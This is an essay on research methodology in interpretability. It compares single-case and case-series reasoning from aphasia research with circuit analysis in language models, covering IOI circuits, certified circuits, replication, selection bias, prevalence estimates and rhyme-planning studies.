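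A later version of the model passed a similar test. It describes each patient with two numbers, *s* for the strength of the connections between meanings and words, and *p* for the strength of those between words and sounds. A patient who says "mat" for "cat" may have chosen the wrong word, or chosen the right word but got its sounds wrong. According to the model, a wrongly chosen word should still be a noun, whereas a sound error could just as well produce "sat". Wrong choices should also make up more of these errors when *p* is large compared with *s*. The proportion of nouns should therefore rise with *p* − *s*, and it did in a series of 94 patients that Schwartz, Dell and others studied.

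A series can also expose a misleading pair of single cases. In published cases, some patients' naming errors were nearly all errors of meaning, while other patients produced mostly nonwords, which looks like a double dissociation. But in an earlier series of 21 patients, both kinds of error depended heavily on how severe the naming problem was. Errors of meaning first rose with severity and then fell, while nonwords were rare in mild cases and very common in severe ones. Two patients from opposite ends of this range could therefore appear to have damage to different parts when one simply had more damage than the other. The series of 94 then showed that severity didn't explain everything, because some patients who were poor at naming produced far fewer nonwords than their severity predicted. The researchers had at first attributed naming problems to changes throughout the network, such as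 activation fading too quickly. The later model instead allows damage to weaken one set of connections more than the other.

Lambon Ralph, Patterson and Plaut (2011), in *Finite case series or infinite single-case studies?*, consider case series generally superior to single cases. Patients vary, and a researcher who studies only one cannot estimate how much. In one project they describe, researchers screened 50 people with Broca's aphasia for those who handle irregular past tenses better than regular ones, and found only ten. A report on one of the ten would have been accurate, but readers could not have learned from it that most such patients do not show this pattern.

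Nickels and colleagues don't accept that either single-patient studies or case series are superior. A good single-patient study uses many kinds of experiment to study one question. Few case series do this, because it takes too long and is too demanding for the patients. An interpretability researcher faces a similar choice between a detailed attribution graph of one prompt and a simpler, automated analysis of thousands.

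Even Caramazza has worked with larger samples. Ruml, Caramazza and colleagues (2003) used data from 50 Italian patients to evaluate several theories of word production in *Interactivity and Continuity in Normal and Aphasic Language Production*. This is consistent with the 1988 argument, which was about averaging patients, not how many a researcher may study.

### When an exception counts against a theory

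A researcher who analyses many cases will find some that don't fit, but an apparent exception may be only random variation. Nickels and colleagues describe a treatment study in which patients who at first could name none of a set of pictures named between 13% and 88% of them after practising matching words to the pictures. Yet a statistical test found no significant difference in how much the practice had helped each patient. The same kind of test found real differences between patients in another study, on whether hints about a word's sound or spelling helped them to say it. So the range of scores across cases is a poor guide to whether the cases really differ.

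If the exception is real, its cause may still lie outside the theory's scope, like the hearing problem in an earlier example. In the series of 94 patients, nine made almost exclusively errors of meaning, a pattern the model didn't predict for people with below-normal accuracy. Further tests showed that some of them had trouble understanding the concepts. The model assumes that people understand the concepts, so these patients weren't evidence against it. Other deviations came from the way the model treated missing answers. Three patients remained unexplained, and Schwartz and Dell accept that these patients challenge the underlying theory, possibly including its assumption that activation flows as strongly from sounds back to words as it does from words to sounds. Only the patients who deviated received the extra tests, a practice that Nickels and colleagues object to.

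An exception can also show that a theory is incomplete, even if it is right about most cases. Fischer-Baum and Rapp studied 12 people with spelling impairments who kept inserting letters from words they had written earlier. If this happens because the right letter is too weakly activated, people who make more spelling errors of other kinds should also repeat more letters. Eleven patients fitted this prediction, but one repeated far more letters than expected. Further testing showed that he repeated himself in many tasks, including naming and remembering shapes. They kept the original explanation for the other eleven and proposed a second cause for him, an inability to suppress earlier responses.

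An exception is harder to interpret when the theory can be adjusted to allow for it. Woollams and colleagues tested 51 people with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what words mean. The amount of this knowledge a patient had left explained half the variation in how well they read irregular words such as "pint". Three patients read much better than expected. This could mean that reading irregular words doesn't depend on knowing their meaning, and that the disease usually happens to damage both abilities. Woollams and colleagues suggested instead that people differ in how much they relied on meaning when reading before they became ill. All three later developed the reading problem, which fits this suggestion but would also fit the disease having spread to a separate reading system. Schwartz and Dell point out that there was no evidence that the patients had differed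 before they became ill.

This last difficulty is less serious with a language model. If someone explains an exceptional prompt by saying the model uses a different route, another researcher can run the intact model on that prompt and look for the route.

### Three thousand circuits for one task

The closest counterpart to a case series in interpretability is a February 2026 study of IOI by Franco and colleagues, whose account of two kinds of IOI circuit in GPT-2 small was discussed earlier. The study resembles a case series because they analysed every prompt the same way and kept the results separate. The resemblance is limited because the prompts are items, not individuals, and the study has only three individuals, which are the models GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B.

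The researchers wrote 15 versions of the IOI sentence, such as "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to" and "While Jack and Kelly were working at the house, Jack gave a snack to". Each version came in two orders, with the correct name either second, as in these examples, or first. They made 3,000 prompts, 100 for each of the 30 combinations, by changing the names, places and objects. They traced a circuit for every prompt the model answered correctly, so the results don't cover the model's mistakes.

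The tracing works backwards from the output. It first identifies the components that directly raise the score of the correct name. If one of these is an attention head, the method then looks for why the head attended to a particular token. It splits the head's input into signals, each of which comes from one earlier component and points in one direction that the head responds to. It removes the most influential signals one at a time until the head's attention to that token falls below a threshold, which is 2.5 times the attention each token would receive if the head spread its attention evenly. With 20 tokens, an even share would be 0.05 and the threshold would be 0.125. The removed signals become connections in the circuit, and the method repeats the procedure for the heads that sent them.

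Franco and colleagues compared two circuits by treating each as a set of components and calculating the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the overlap that Hanna and colleagues used. The distance is 0 for identical circuits and 1 for circuits with no components in common.

The researchers then grouped the circuits by average-linkage clustering. Each circuit starts in its own group. The procedure merges the two groups whose members are closest on average, and repeats until all the circuits are in one group. It doesn't use the wording or the order of the names, so if the groups match either of these, the match comes from the circuits.

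The circuits in GPT-2 small formed two clearly separated groups by name order. Those in Pythia-160M grouped by wording, with little sign of a division by name order. The circuits in Gemma-2 2B showed some separation by name order, but the boundary was blurred and several groups mixed name orders and wordings.

These groups depended on how detailed the comparison was. A "component" could be a head or MLP, a connection between two of them, or a connection plus the direction of its signal. GPT-2 small has 156 possible components at the coarsest level and 658,944 at the finest. An average circuit used 224 of those at the finest level, where the groups were also most distinct. At the coarsest level, circuits for different kinds of prompt looked more alike, which suggests the model often uses the same heads but connects them differently. Someone who only listed the important heads could therefore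 have concluded that GPT-2 small has one IOI circuit.

### How different the groups are

The groups are easy to see in Franco and colleagues' diagrams, but the circuits within a group still differ a great deal. The researchers divided the average distance within each group by the average distance among all of that model's circuits, so a value of 1 means that circuits in the group are no more alike than the model's circuits overall. The values were 0.98 and 0.96 for the two name orders in GPT-2 small. For the 15 wordings, they ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 in Pythia and from 0.94 to 0.99 in Gemma.

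These values make some groups look more alike than they are, because a group that contains half of the circuits also has a large influence on the overall average. If all the groups for a given model are the same size, this can be corrected with some arithmetic. With two equal groups and an average value of 0.97, circuits from different groups must have a value of about 1.03 for the overall average to be 1. They are therefore about 6% further apart than circuits from the same group (1.03/0.97). The same calculation for the other groups gives these approximate figures:

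| Model | Extra distance when the name order differs | Extra distance when the wording differs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6% | 7% |
| Pythia-160M | 3% | 14% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 2% | 3% |

The figures for Pythia and Gemma agree with the diagrams. Those for GPT-2 small are more surprising, because changing the wording separates its circuits about as much as changing the name order does. This is compatible with the diagram, because a small difference that appears in nearly every comparison can divide the circuits neatly in two, while a difference of the same average size that is large for some wordings and negligible for others won't. But the diagram doesn't show that GPT-2 small's circuits are insensitive to wording.

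In GPT-2 small and Pythia, circuits traced from prompts with the same name order or wording are more alike than circuits traced from other pairs of prompts. This is evidence against each model having a single circuit for IOI, since any differences between the traced circuits would then be small and unrelated to the type of prompt. It is also evidence against every prompt having an unrelated circuit, in which case there would be little point in analysing one prompt because the result would not apply to any other. Gemma's results are closer to what unrelated circuits would produce, and Franco and colleagues suggest that its circuits depend on finer details of the prompt than the two they varied.

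The distances may exaggerate how much the mechanism changes. A signal that only just matters could be above the threshold on one prompt and below it on another, even though the model is doing almost the same thing. Differences in circuit size also add to the distance. GPT-2 small's circuits averaged 201 components when the correct name came first and 247 when it came second, and two circuits of those sizes would be 0.19 apart even if the larger contained all of the smaller. The threshold depends on the number of tokens, so it could affect long and short wordings differently. That can't explain why GPT-2 small's circuits divide by name order, though, because swapping two names doesn't change the length of the sentence.

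Franco and colleagues think that groups like these could partly explain why Méloux and colleagues found that circuits change from one sample of prompts to another. If a sample includes more prompts of one type, an averaged circuit will shift towards the mechanism for that type.

### Choosing a typical circuit

Nobody can read thousands of circuits, so Franco and colleagues chose one "representative" circuit for each group, the one with the smallest average distance to the others. This circuit comes from a real prompt, so the model used its combination of components at least once. That avoids the problem Caramazza and McCloskey raised with averaging across patients.

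The most typical circuit in a group may still share little with most of the others. This can happen when the circuits in the group are almost as far from each other as from circuits outside it, as many of Gemma's are. A study that reports a representative circuit should therefore also report its average distance from the other members, just as a study that reports a mean should also report a standard deviation.

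Representatives let researchers see what differs between groups. Franco and colleagues compared the signals that each head received in two representatives. In GPT-2 small, one head in layer 5 received nearly the same signals whichever name came first. In another case, a head in layer 3 of one circuit received much the same information as a different head in layer 4 of the other. The layer 9 head that copies the correct name, mentioned earlier, appears in both circuits but receives different signals in each. Comparing only lists of heads would have led to the misleading conclusions that the layer 9 head was a match and the heads in layers 3 and 4 were a mismatch.

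In Pythia, the researchers compared the circuits for "were working at the" and "were commuting to the". The two circuits belonged to different groups, but most of their closely matching signals went to the same heads, with "Marco" in one circuit where the other had "Jack". Pythia may therefore process the two sentences more similarly than one would expect from the grouping. In Gemma, two closely related wordings shared only some of their signals, and some heads that appeared in both representative circuits received almost unrelated input.

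### Circuits that survive a change of examples

Franco and colleagues deal with variation between prompts by dividing the prompts into groups. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) instead keep one circuit for the whole set and remove the parts that depend on which examples the researcher happened to choose, because swapping a few examples for equivalent ones can change a circuit unpredictably. In image recognition, a circuit found with photographs of crocodiles on land may do badly on crocodiles in water.

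Their procedure can be added to any method for finding circuits. It deletes most of the examples at random, finds a circuit using the rest, and repeats this many times. The final circuit includes components that appear in nearly all of the resulting circuits and excludes those that appear in almost none. The procedure makes no decision about the components in between. In their crocodile example, it kept neurons that respond to teeth and left out some that respond to birds.

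This makes it possible to prove how many changes to the examples a decision can withstand. Let *q* be the probability of deleting each example and τ the share of runs that have to agree. The number of insertions, deletions or substitutions covered by the guarantee is

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log *q*, rounded down.

If *q* is 0.9 and τ is 0.95, r is 5. An altered example can only affect the runs that keep it. With a 90% chance of deletion, all five altered examples are absent from 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the runs, and those runs give the same circuits as before. At worst, a component's inclusion or exclusion is reversed in all of the other 41%. A component that appeared in more than 95% of the circuits would then still appear in more than 54%, so changing five examples can't turn a majority for including it into a majority against. Anani and colleagues make the stronger claim that the circuit stays the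 same, but this reasoning alone doesn't rule out an included component becoming undecided.

The guarantee requires deleting many of the examples. If each run kept half of them on average, r would be 0 for any τ below 1, so the procedure could not guarantee that a decision would stay the same after even one substitution.

Anani and colleagues tested the procedure on image models and on GPT-2 small, using IOI, a harder version of IOI and a task about choosing a larger number. The certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary circuits on unusual images, and the certified language circuits did at least as well as ordinary ones with up to 80% fewer connections. Typical gains were smaller, but the results suggest that many components in ordinary circuits are included because of the particular examples used and aren't needed for the task.

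A stable circuit may still be an average that describes no single prompt. If half of the examples have the correct name first and half have it second, replacing five of several hundred will hardly change the mixture, so a circuit that combines two mechanisms could pass the test. The guarantee covers only a few changes, so it doesn't extend to a new set of prompts with different wording. It also isn't useful for a worked example, because replacing the only prompt replaces all the data.

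### Four ways to repeat a worked example

"Replicating" a worked example could mean running the same prompt again, rewording it, changing its content or changing the task. Each of these tests a different claim:

| What changes | Example | What a matching result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The Dallas prompt again | The original result wasn't a mistake in the analysis |
| Wording | "Austin is the answer to" becomes "The capital is" | The mechanism doesn't depend on the phrasing |
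| Content | Dallas becomes Oakland | The mechanism works for other facts of the same kind |
| Task | Naming a capital becomes naming a governor | The mechanism, or part of it, has more than one use |

Running the same prompt again is the weakest test, because the model's activations are the same every time. It can catch a programming error or an unlucky random choice in the analysis, but it can't show that the result applies to anything else.

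Rewording the prompt is a stronger test, and Franco and colleagues' results show that a model can fail it in more than one way. Different components in the circuit may do the same job, or the same components may receive different information. Researchers should therefore say which of these changes they are checking for before deciding whether a result has replicated.

Using many prompts doesn't guarantee that the wording varies. A thousand IOI prompts that all begin "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the", with different names filled in, vary the content but test only one wording. Franco and colleagues avoided this problem by using each of their 15 wordings equally often. Medina and Fischer-Baum make a similar point about brain imaging, where some researchers hope that combining hundreds of studies will cancel out the flaws of each. This works if the flaws are independent, but if most studies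 of one mental process also happen to involve another, adding more of them won't separate the two.

Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, took 39 influential features from an attribution graph for the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B and checked how they responded when Oakland replaced Dallas and the answer became Sacramento. A feature counted as transferred if its pattern of activity on the two prompts had a cosine similarity above 0.80. By this standard, 25 features (64%) transferred. Of the model's 26 layers, these features were in layer 6 on average, and the 14 that did not transfer were in layer 16 on average.

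The two-step explanation predicts that some features should not transfer, because each prompt should activate features for its own state and then for that state's capital. A transfer rate of 64% is therefore not in itself a partial failure to replicate. Features for "capital" and "containing" were active on both prompts, as they should be if the model handles both questions in the same way. Features for Texas, and those that promote "Austin" as the answer, were active only on the Dallas prompt, while features for California and "Sacramento" replaced them on the Oakland prompt. If the Texas features had been just as active on the Oakland prompt, that would have been evidence against the explanation.

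Birardi's evidence comes from only one pair of prompts and is correlational. It shows which features were active but not whether the model used them to find the answer. Lindsey and colleagues' swap of Texas for California in Haiku is better evidence on that point, though it comes from a different model. Birardi describes the results as a proof of concept and plans to repeat the test with all the US states.

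The study's more practical contribution is to make such repetitions faster. Birardi cites an estimate that an experienced researcher needs about two hours to analyse one attribution graph, and reports that the automated version takes 10 to 20 minutes. It uses fixed rules to test each feature on a set of related prompts and label it by the words that activate it. At two hours each, Franco and colleagues' 3,000 prompts would have taken 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work.

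Automating the analysis can also produce false failures. When Birardi applied the English version of the method to a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit", it found no valid groups of features. The related prompts were still in English, and the method's list of function words contained no French ones. Adding French prompts improved the results. Someone who saw only the first attempt might have concluded that the model finds opposites differently in French, when the problem was in the analysis. Failed repetitions therefore need as much scrutiny as exceptional cases.

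Changing the task tests how general a component is. A negative result doesn't refute the original explanation, because Haiku could find capitals in two steps even if none of the same features helped it to name governors. A positive result would show that the model reuses part of its machinery. The large overlap that Hanna and colleagues found between their two circuits for countries and capitals is a hint of this. But shared components can do different things in different tasks, so a researcher who wants to show that a mechanism carries over has to compare both which components are involved and what they do in each task.

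## How selection and number of examples change the evidence

An attribution graph is much better evidence that a mechanism is common if the researcher drew the prompt at random than if they tried twenty prompts and published the only one that worked. Readers can't tell which happened unless the researcher explains how they chose the prompt and how many others they tried.

### Likelihood ratios

Davies used a likelihood ratio to weigh a double dissociation. A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if another is true. The higher the ratio, the more strongly the observation favours the first hypothesis.

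Suppose a mechanism operates on either 90% or 10% of the prompts in a population, and nobody knows which. A researcher draws one prompt at random and finds the mechanism operating on it. This result had a probability of 0.9 if the mechanism is common and 0.1 if it is rare, so it favours the mechanism being common by 9 to 1. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now be 90% confident that the mechanism is common.

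Now suppose the researcher tries *n* random prompts and reports only that the mechanism appeared on at least one of them. The ratio becomes

(1 − 0.1ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

| Prompts tried | Chance of at least one success if common | Chance of at least one success if rare | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 5.2 |
| 5 | Almost 1 | 0.41 | 2.4 |
| 10 | Almost 1 | 0.65 | 1.5 |
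| 20 | Almost 1 | 0.88 | 1.14 |

A researcher who tries 20 prompts will probably have an example to publish even if the mechanism is rare. The example still proves that the mechanism exists, but it gives almost no evidence of how common the mechanism is.

Reporting the failures would restore the missing evidence. If the researcher tries random prompts one at a time and stops at the first success, the ratio for a success on attempt *t* is 9^(2 − *t*), which is 9 for the first attempt, 1 for the second and 1/81 for the fourth. One success after three failures is strong evidence that the mechanism is rare, provided each failure means the mechanism was absent.

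### The cases that nobody counts

Goldberg complained in 1995 that neuropsychologists left out how many "mundane" patients they had to sift through to find a few with strong dissociations. Goldberg suspected that these rare patients might be statistical aberrations. Earlier enthusiasm for dissociations in amnesia had led researchers to claim that brain damage always disrupts new memories more than old ones. This claim inspired ambitious theories before other researchers refuted it.

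A defender of these studies could answer that strong dissociations are rare only because strokes seldom damage just one component, but this answer relies on universality, which Goldberg rejects. Researchers who study language models choose what to ablate, so they have less reason to blame an imprecise lesion when a mechanism seldom appears, although their tools may have missed the mechanism.

Attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this figure is hard to quantify precisely. They describe their published cases as "undoubtedly a biased sample" shaped by the limitations of their tools. They couldn't tell what the model was doing on the other three quarters, so those prompts are not evidence that a mechanism was absent. If every readable graph showed a particular mechanism, that mechanism could operate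 on anywhere from about 25% to 100% of the prompts.

Readable graphs may also overrepresent mechanisms that are easy to read. Suppose a mechanism operates on half of all prompts, and researchers can make sense of the graph for 40% of the prompts where it operates and 10% of the rest. They will then understand 25% of their graphs (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1), about the share that Lindsey and colleagues report. If they count only those graphs, they will estimate the mechanism's prevalence at 80% (0.20/0.25) instead of 50%.

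A low success rate also weakens negative results. Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only modest evidence that it was safe, because their method could easily have missed a problem. If the method had a one in four chance of detecting a dangerous mechanism and never gave false alarms, finding nothing would favour safety by only 1 to 0.75, or about 1.33 to 1.

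### Estimating prevalence

A mechanism's prevalence in a population of prompts, γ, can be any value from 0 to 1, not just 10% or 90%. Suppose the researcher considers all these values equally likely before collecting any data (a uniform prior). The probability of finding the mechanism on *k* of *n* random prompts is proportional to γ^*k* × (1 − γ)^(*n* − *k*). With a uniform prior, the updated distribution for γ has the same shape and is called Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k* + 1). Its 95% lower bound is the value that γ exceeds with 95% probability.

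| Mechanism found on | 95% lower bound on prevalence |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 prompts | 0.22 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.64 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.76 |
| 59 of 59 | 0.95 |

If all *n* prompts show the mechanism, the bound is 0.05^(1/(*n* + 1)), so it takes 58 successes without a failure to be 95% sure that the mechanism operates on at least 95% of prompts. The first row depends heavily on the prior. A standard method that uses no prior gives a lower bound of 0.05 after one success, but after 59 successes its bound is almost the same as the table's.

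These bounds require a random sample from a stated population. The 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 are such a population, and a computer can draw 59 of them at random. If a researcher instead makes up 59 sums that seem typical, the formula still gives 0.95, but the population that figure applies to is unknown.

Sometimes no sampling is necessary. Lindsey and colleagues plotted the activity of individual features in Haiku on all 10,000 sums. They then found that a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in very different texts, such as tables of astronomical measurements and journal citations. They found these texts by looking at where the feature was active, and the texts often gave a reason to expect a number ending in 5. These examples show that the feature is useful in surprising places, but not how often Haiku uses it when a text calls for such a sum.

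### Small samples of people

*Bayesian inference of population prevalence* (Ince, Paton and colleagues, 2021) proposes that researchers in psychology and neuroscience estimate an effect's prevalence by testing each person separately and counting how many show it, rather than testing whether the average across people differs from zero. In one of the paper's simulations, the effect was positive in some people and negative in others, so the true average was zero, but 32 of 50 people individually showed a significant effect.

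Their method allows for false positives. If a test wrongly detects an effect in a share α of the people who don't have it, the probability that a random person tests positive is

θ = γ + α(1 − γ).

With a uniform prior, the most probable value of γ is (*k*/*n* − α)/(1 − α), or zero if this is negative. If 24 of 30 people test positive and α is 0.05, the estimate is 0.79, with a 96% interval of 0.61 to 0.91. In this formula, γ is the share of people in whom this test would detect a real effect, so it doesn't include people whose effects are too small to detect.

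Ince and colleagues argue that testing a few people thoroughly can provide stronger evidence than testing many people briefly. They compare a simulated study of 50 people, whose average differed from zero with a p-value of 0.008, with a study in which two of five people have a significant effect. They give the second study a p-value of 0.0012, but this is the probability that at least three of five people would test positive by chance. The probability for at least two is 0.023, which is higher than 0.008, so the example would support their argument only if three people tested positive.

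Such a p-value also tests only the claim that nobody has the effect. The prevalence estimate is more informative, and after two positive results in five people, its 95% lower bound is only about 0.11. A small sample can therefore be convincing evidence that some people have an effect but weak evidence that most people do.

Repeated success also protects against chance findings. Ince and colleagues calculate that it would take 400 analyses on average to get a false positive in two different people, compared with 20 for one. This protection disappears if researchers can choose which results to report. With a false positive rate of 5%, someone who tests 20 prompts for a mechanism that is absent in all of them has a 26% chance of getting at least two false positives, and could present two of them as a finding and its replication.

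*Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* treats each participant as an independent replication, so prevalence is the probability that the experiment will work on the next person. Prevalence across prompts would be just as useful, because it would be the chance that a worked example's explanation holds for a new prompt. But prompts are often much less independent of each other than people are.

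Medical researchers face a similar problem when they repeatedly measure one patient. *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (Daza, 2026) defines the population in such a study as all the periods in which that person could receive one of the treatments. The nearest equivalent in interpretability would be all the prompts of some kind that one model could receive. In one of Daza's studies, a participant had short nights in some of eight periods and normal nights in the others, while a sensor measured blood sugar about 103 times a day. Despite the hundreds of readings, there were only eight periods to compare. The first analysis found that short nights slightly raised blood sugar (p = 0.023). After the researchers adjusted for other influences, the effect was no longer detectable (p = 0.66).

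### Prompts that resemble each other

Researchers often produce large sets of prompts by filling different names or places into a few templates. A mechanism that operates on one prompt from a template may be more likely to operate on the others. If the results for two prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.5, and the mechanism operates on half of all prompts, the two results will match 75% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated prompts.

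If each prompt's result has variance σ² and results from the same template have correlation ρ, the average over a template's *m* prompts has variance σ²[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]/*m*, instead of the σ²/*m* that independent prompts would give. Dividing the total number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ therefore gives the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative. With ρ = 0.5, 30 templates with 100 prompts each are as informative as 3,000/50.5, or about 59, independent prompts.

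| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Equivalent number of independent prompts (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 55 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 59 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 60 |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 545 |

Adding prompts to the same 30 templates cannot raise the equivalent number of independent prompts above 60, but spreading 3,000 prompts over 300 templates instead of 30 makes them about nine times as informative. If a mechanism operated on all 3,000 prompts from 30 templates, the lower bound on its prevalence would be about 0.95, compared with 0.999 for 3,000 independent prompts. Even the lower figure assumes that the templates are a random sample of the ways to phrase the task. The families of circuits that Franco and colleagues found give good reason to expect some correlation, though the figure of 0.5 is invented.

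Ma and Rui's rhyming experiment in *Where's the Plan?* (2026) shows how much the choice of examples can matter. They used five pairs of prompts, each with two versions of a line that ended in different words, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied a model's activity from one version into the other and checked whether the next line rhymed with the last word of the version they had copied from. They generated 100 lines, 20 per pair. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, copying the activity at the line break changed the rhyme in 63% of lines, but the rates for the five pairs ranged from 40% to 90%.

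If the 100 lines were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.53 to 0.72. Ma and Rui treated the pairs as independent and resampled whole pairs, which gave 0.48 to 0.78. The 100 lines were therefore about as informative as 40 independent ones. Resampling only five pairs tends to understate the uncertainty. A standard interval calculated from five values would be roughly 0.4 to 0.9.

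### How often models plan their rhymes

Lindsey and colleagues found planned words, such as Haiku's "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it", in about half of the poems they investigated. They don't give the total number of poems. The 95% interval for the prevalence would be 0.15 to 0.85 if they found planned words in 2 of 4 poems, and 0.35 to 0.65 if they found them in 20 of 40.

They offer two explanations for the other half. Haiku may not always plan, or their substitute for the model may lack features for some of the planned words. Haiku plans in about half of these poems if the method detects every plan, but could be planning in all of them if the method misses half.

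"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes a further test in which researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems. Claude 3.5 Haiku ended the next line with the inserted word 70% of the time. A random sample is much better evidence than a few chosen successes, but this result measures how often the model follows an inserted plan, not how often it makes its own.

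In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the "grab it" line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as planning only if it promoted a later word and if suppressing it early both removed that word and changed the words leading up to it. No feature met both conditions. The features promoting "habit" mattered only when the model was about to write that word, so the researchers concluded that the model had improvised.

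The same model did plan when writing code. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. At the point where it could either write a comma or close the bracket, a feature was already promoting the "1" that would later identify the second element. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket, and its program failed. Across 60 programming tasks, the model switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next. The researchers kept only tasks the model solved, so the results may not apply to those it fails.

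Nainani and colleagues note that many earlier studies of planning used one prompt or a handful. One reason is the amount of computation required. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so testing every feature at every position in a 100-token text would take about 42 million tests. Nainani and colleagues avoid most of these tests by first discarding features that don't affect the next token.

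Larger studies have reached different conclusions. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tested five Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters on 985 opening lines. When the researchers weakened the features for one rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another, the largest models used the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the new lines didn't seem to lead up to that rhyme, because with the last word removed, the steered models were as likely to produce it from their original line as from the new one.

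Another comparison in that study looked more favourable to planning. Without steering, the models completed their original lines with the original rhyme almost 100% of the time, compared with about 60% for the lines written under steering. However, the researchers point out that the first figure is inflated because they kept only couplets that the model had rhymed successfully.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, criticised the evidence from Haiku for relying on a few persuasive examples from a model that outsiders can't inspect. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on 1,050 lines from ten rhyme families. In one test they deleted the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. All the models chose the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests the rest of the line had led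 up to it. Steering could also change the middle of a line. In Gemma2 9B, it changed a line's ending from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues call this kind of planning universal.

Ma and Rui tested 14 models and reached almost the opposite conclusion. Copying the activity at the line break had a clear effect only in Gemma-3-27B. It did little in the other models, even where a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from that activity. Copying the activity at the last word of the first line worked in most of them.

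| Models | What counted as planning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for possible rhyming words before the line begins | About half of the poems |
| Gemma-2-2B | An early feature that controls both the rhyme and the words before it | Not found in one couplet |
| Five Qwen-3 models | A rhyme set in advance, and a line that leads up to it | The first in larger models, little sign of the second |
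| 23 open models | Steering changes the rhyme, and the line leads up to it | All models, more weakly in small ones |
| 14 open models | Activity at the line break controls the rhyme | One model |

The last two rows conflict less than they seem to. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two kinds of model, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In most models, both teams could change the rhyme only by intervening at the last word of the first line. This doesn't prove that the model chose a rhyme in advance, since it might attend to that word only when it needs a rhyme. The missing-word test is better evidence of planning, but the comparison in Qwen-3 is evidence against it. How many models plan therefore depends on the definition, so a prevalence estimate needs to state which mechanism counts as planning, as well as which population of models it covers.

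### A neuron with several apparent meanings

Selection can also mislead researchers about what a single neuron represents. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early language model from Google. They looked at the ten sentences in each of four datasets that activated a neuron most strongly.

The Quora sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer asked about the meanings of songs. The top sentences from one set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date. The top sentences from novels included one in which a character takes a walkie-talkie out of a coat. A researcher who had only the Quora sentences could have reported that the neuron responds to song titles.

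The neuron was typical. Annotators who didn't know how the sentences had been chosen found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that strongly activated a neuron, compared with 14% of random sets. But neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. The annotators also found patterns in 82% of sets chosen using a random direction in BERT's activations, so a clear pattern was not evidence that a neuron was special.

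Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours with something in common, but both the sentences and what they share will change with the dataset. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

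*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) tried to avoid the illusion by studying neurons that promote a particular next token and by drawing prompts from many datasets. Each neuron's top prompts came from at least two of them. The researchers concede that the illusion could still occur if a neuron responded most strongly in only one kind of text. Using two datasets is better than one, but the top prompts are still selected for the strongest responses, so they don't show what the neuron does the rest of the time.

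BERT dates from 2018. Researchers now usually label features instead of neurons, but they still choose each label by looking at texts that activate the feature. One of the Texas features on the Dallas prompt responds to texts about law and government in Texas. Lindsey and colleagues consider the legal part of its meaning irrelevant to that prompt but possibly important on others.

### Choosing examples on purpose

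Random sampling is a poor way to discover new mechanisms. Most text doesn't rhyme, so a random sample would contain few chances to see a model plan a rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues compare their method to a microscope, whose usefulness depends on the discoveries it makes possible. When the goal is discovery, it makes sense to look where something interesting is likely to happen and to publish the clearest case.

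Choosing examples deliberately is also better for testing theories on hard cases. Two theories of IOI might both predict that a model will get 99% of ordinary prompts right. Each success has a likelihood ratio of 1, so even a million successes would not favour either theory. But suppose that on sentences in which both names occur twice, one theory predicts 90% correct answers and the other 50%. Each success on these sentences favours the first theory by 1.8 to 1, and ten in a row favour it by about 357 to 1. If only one IOI sentence in a thousand had this form, a researcher would need a random sample of about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

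Choosing a prompt for what it contains, and not for how the model responds, doesn't bias the test, but deciding which results to report after seeing them does. Lindsey and colleagues tried to limit this problem by running their follow-up interventions only after choosing a case. Their published graphs are therefore a selection of successes, but the interventions could still have failed.

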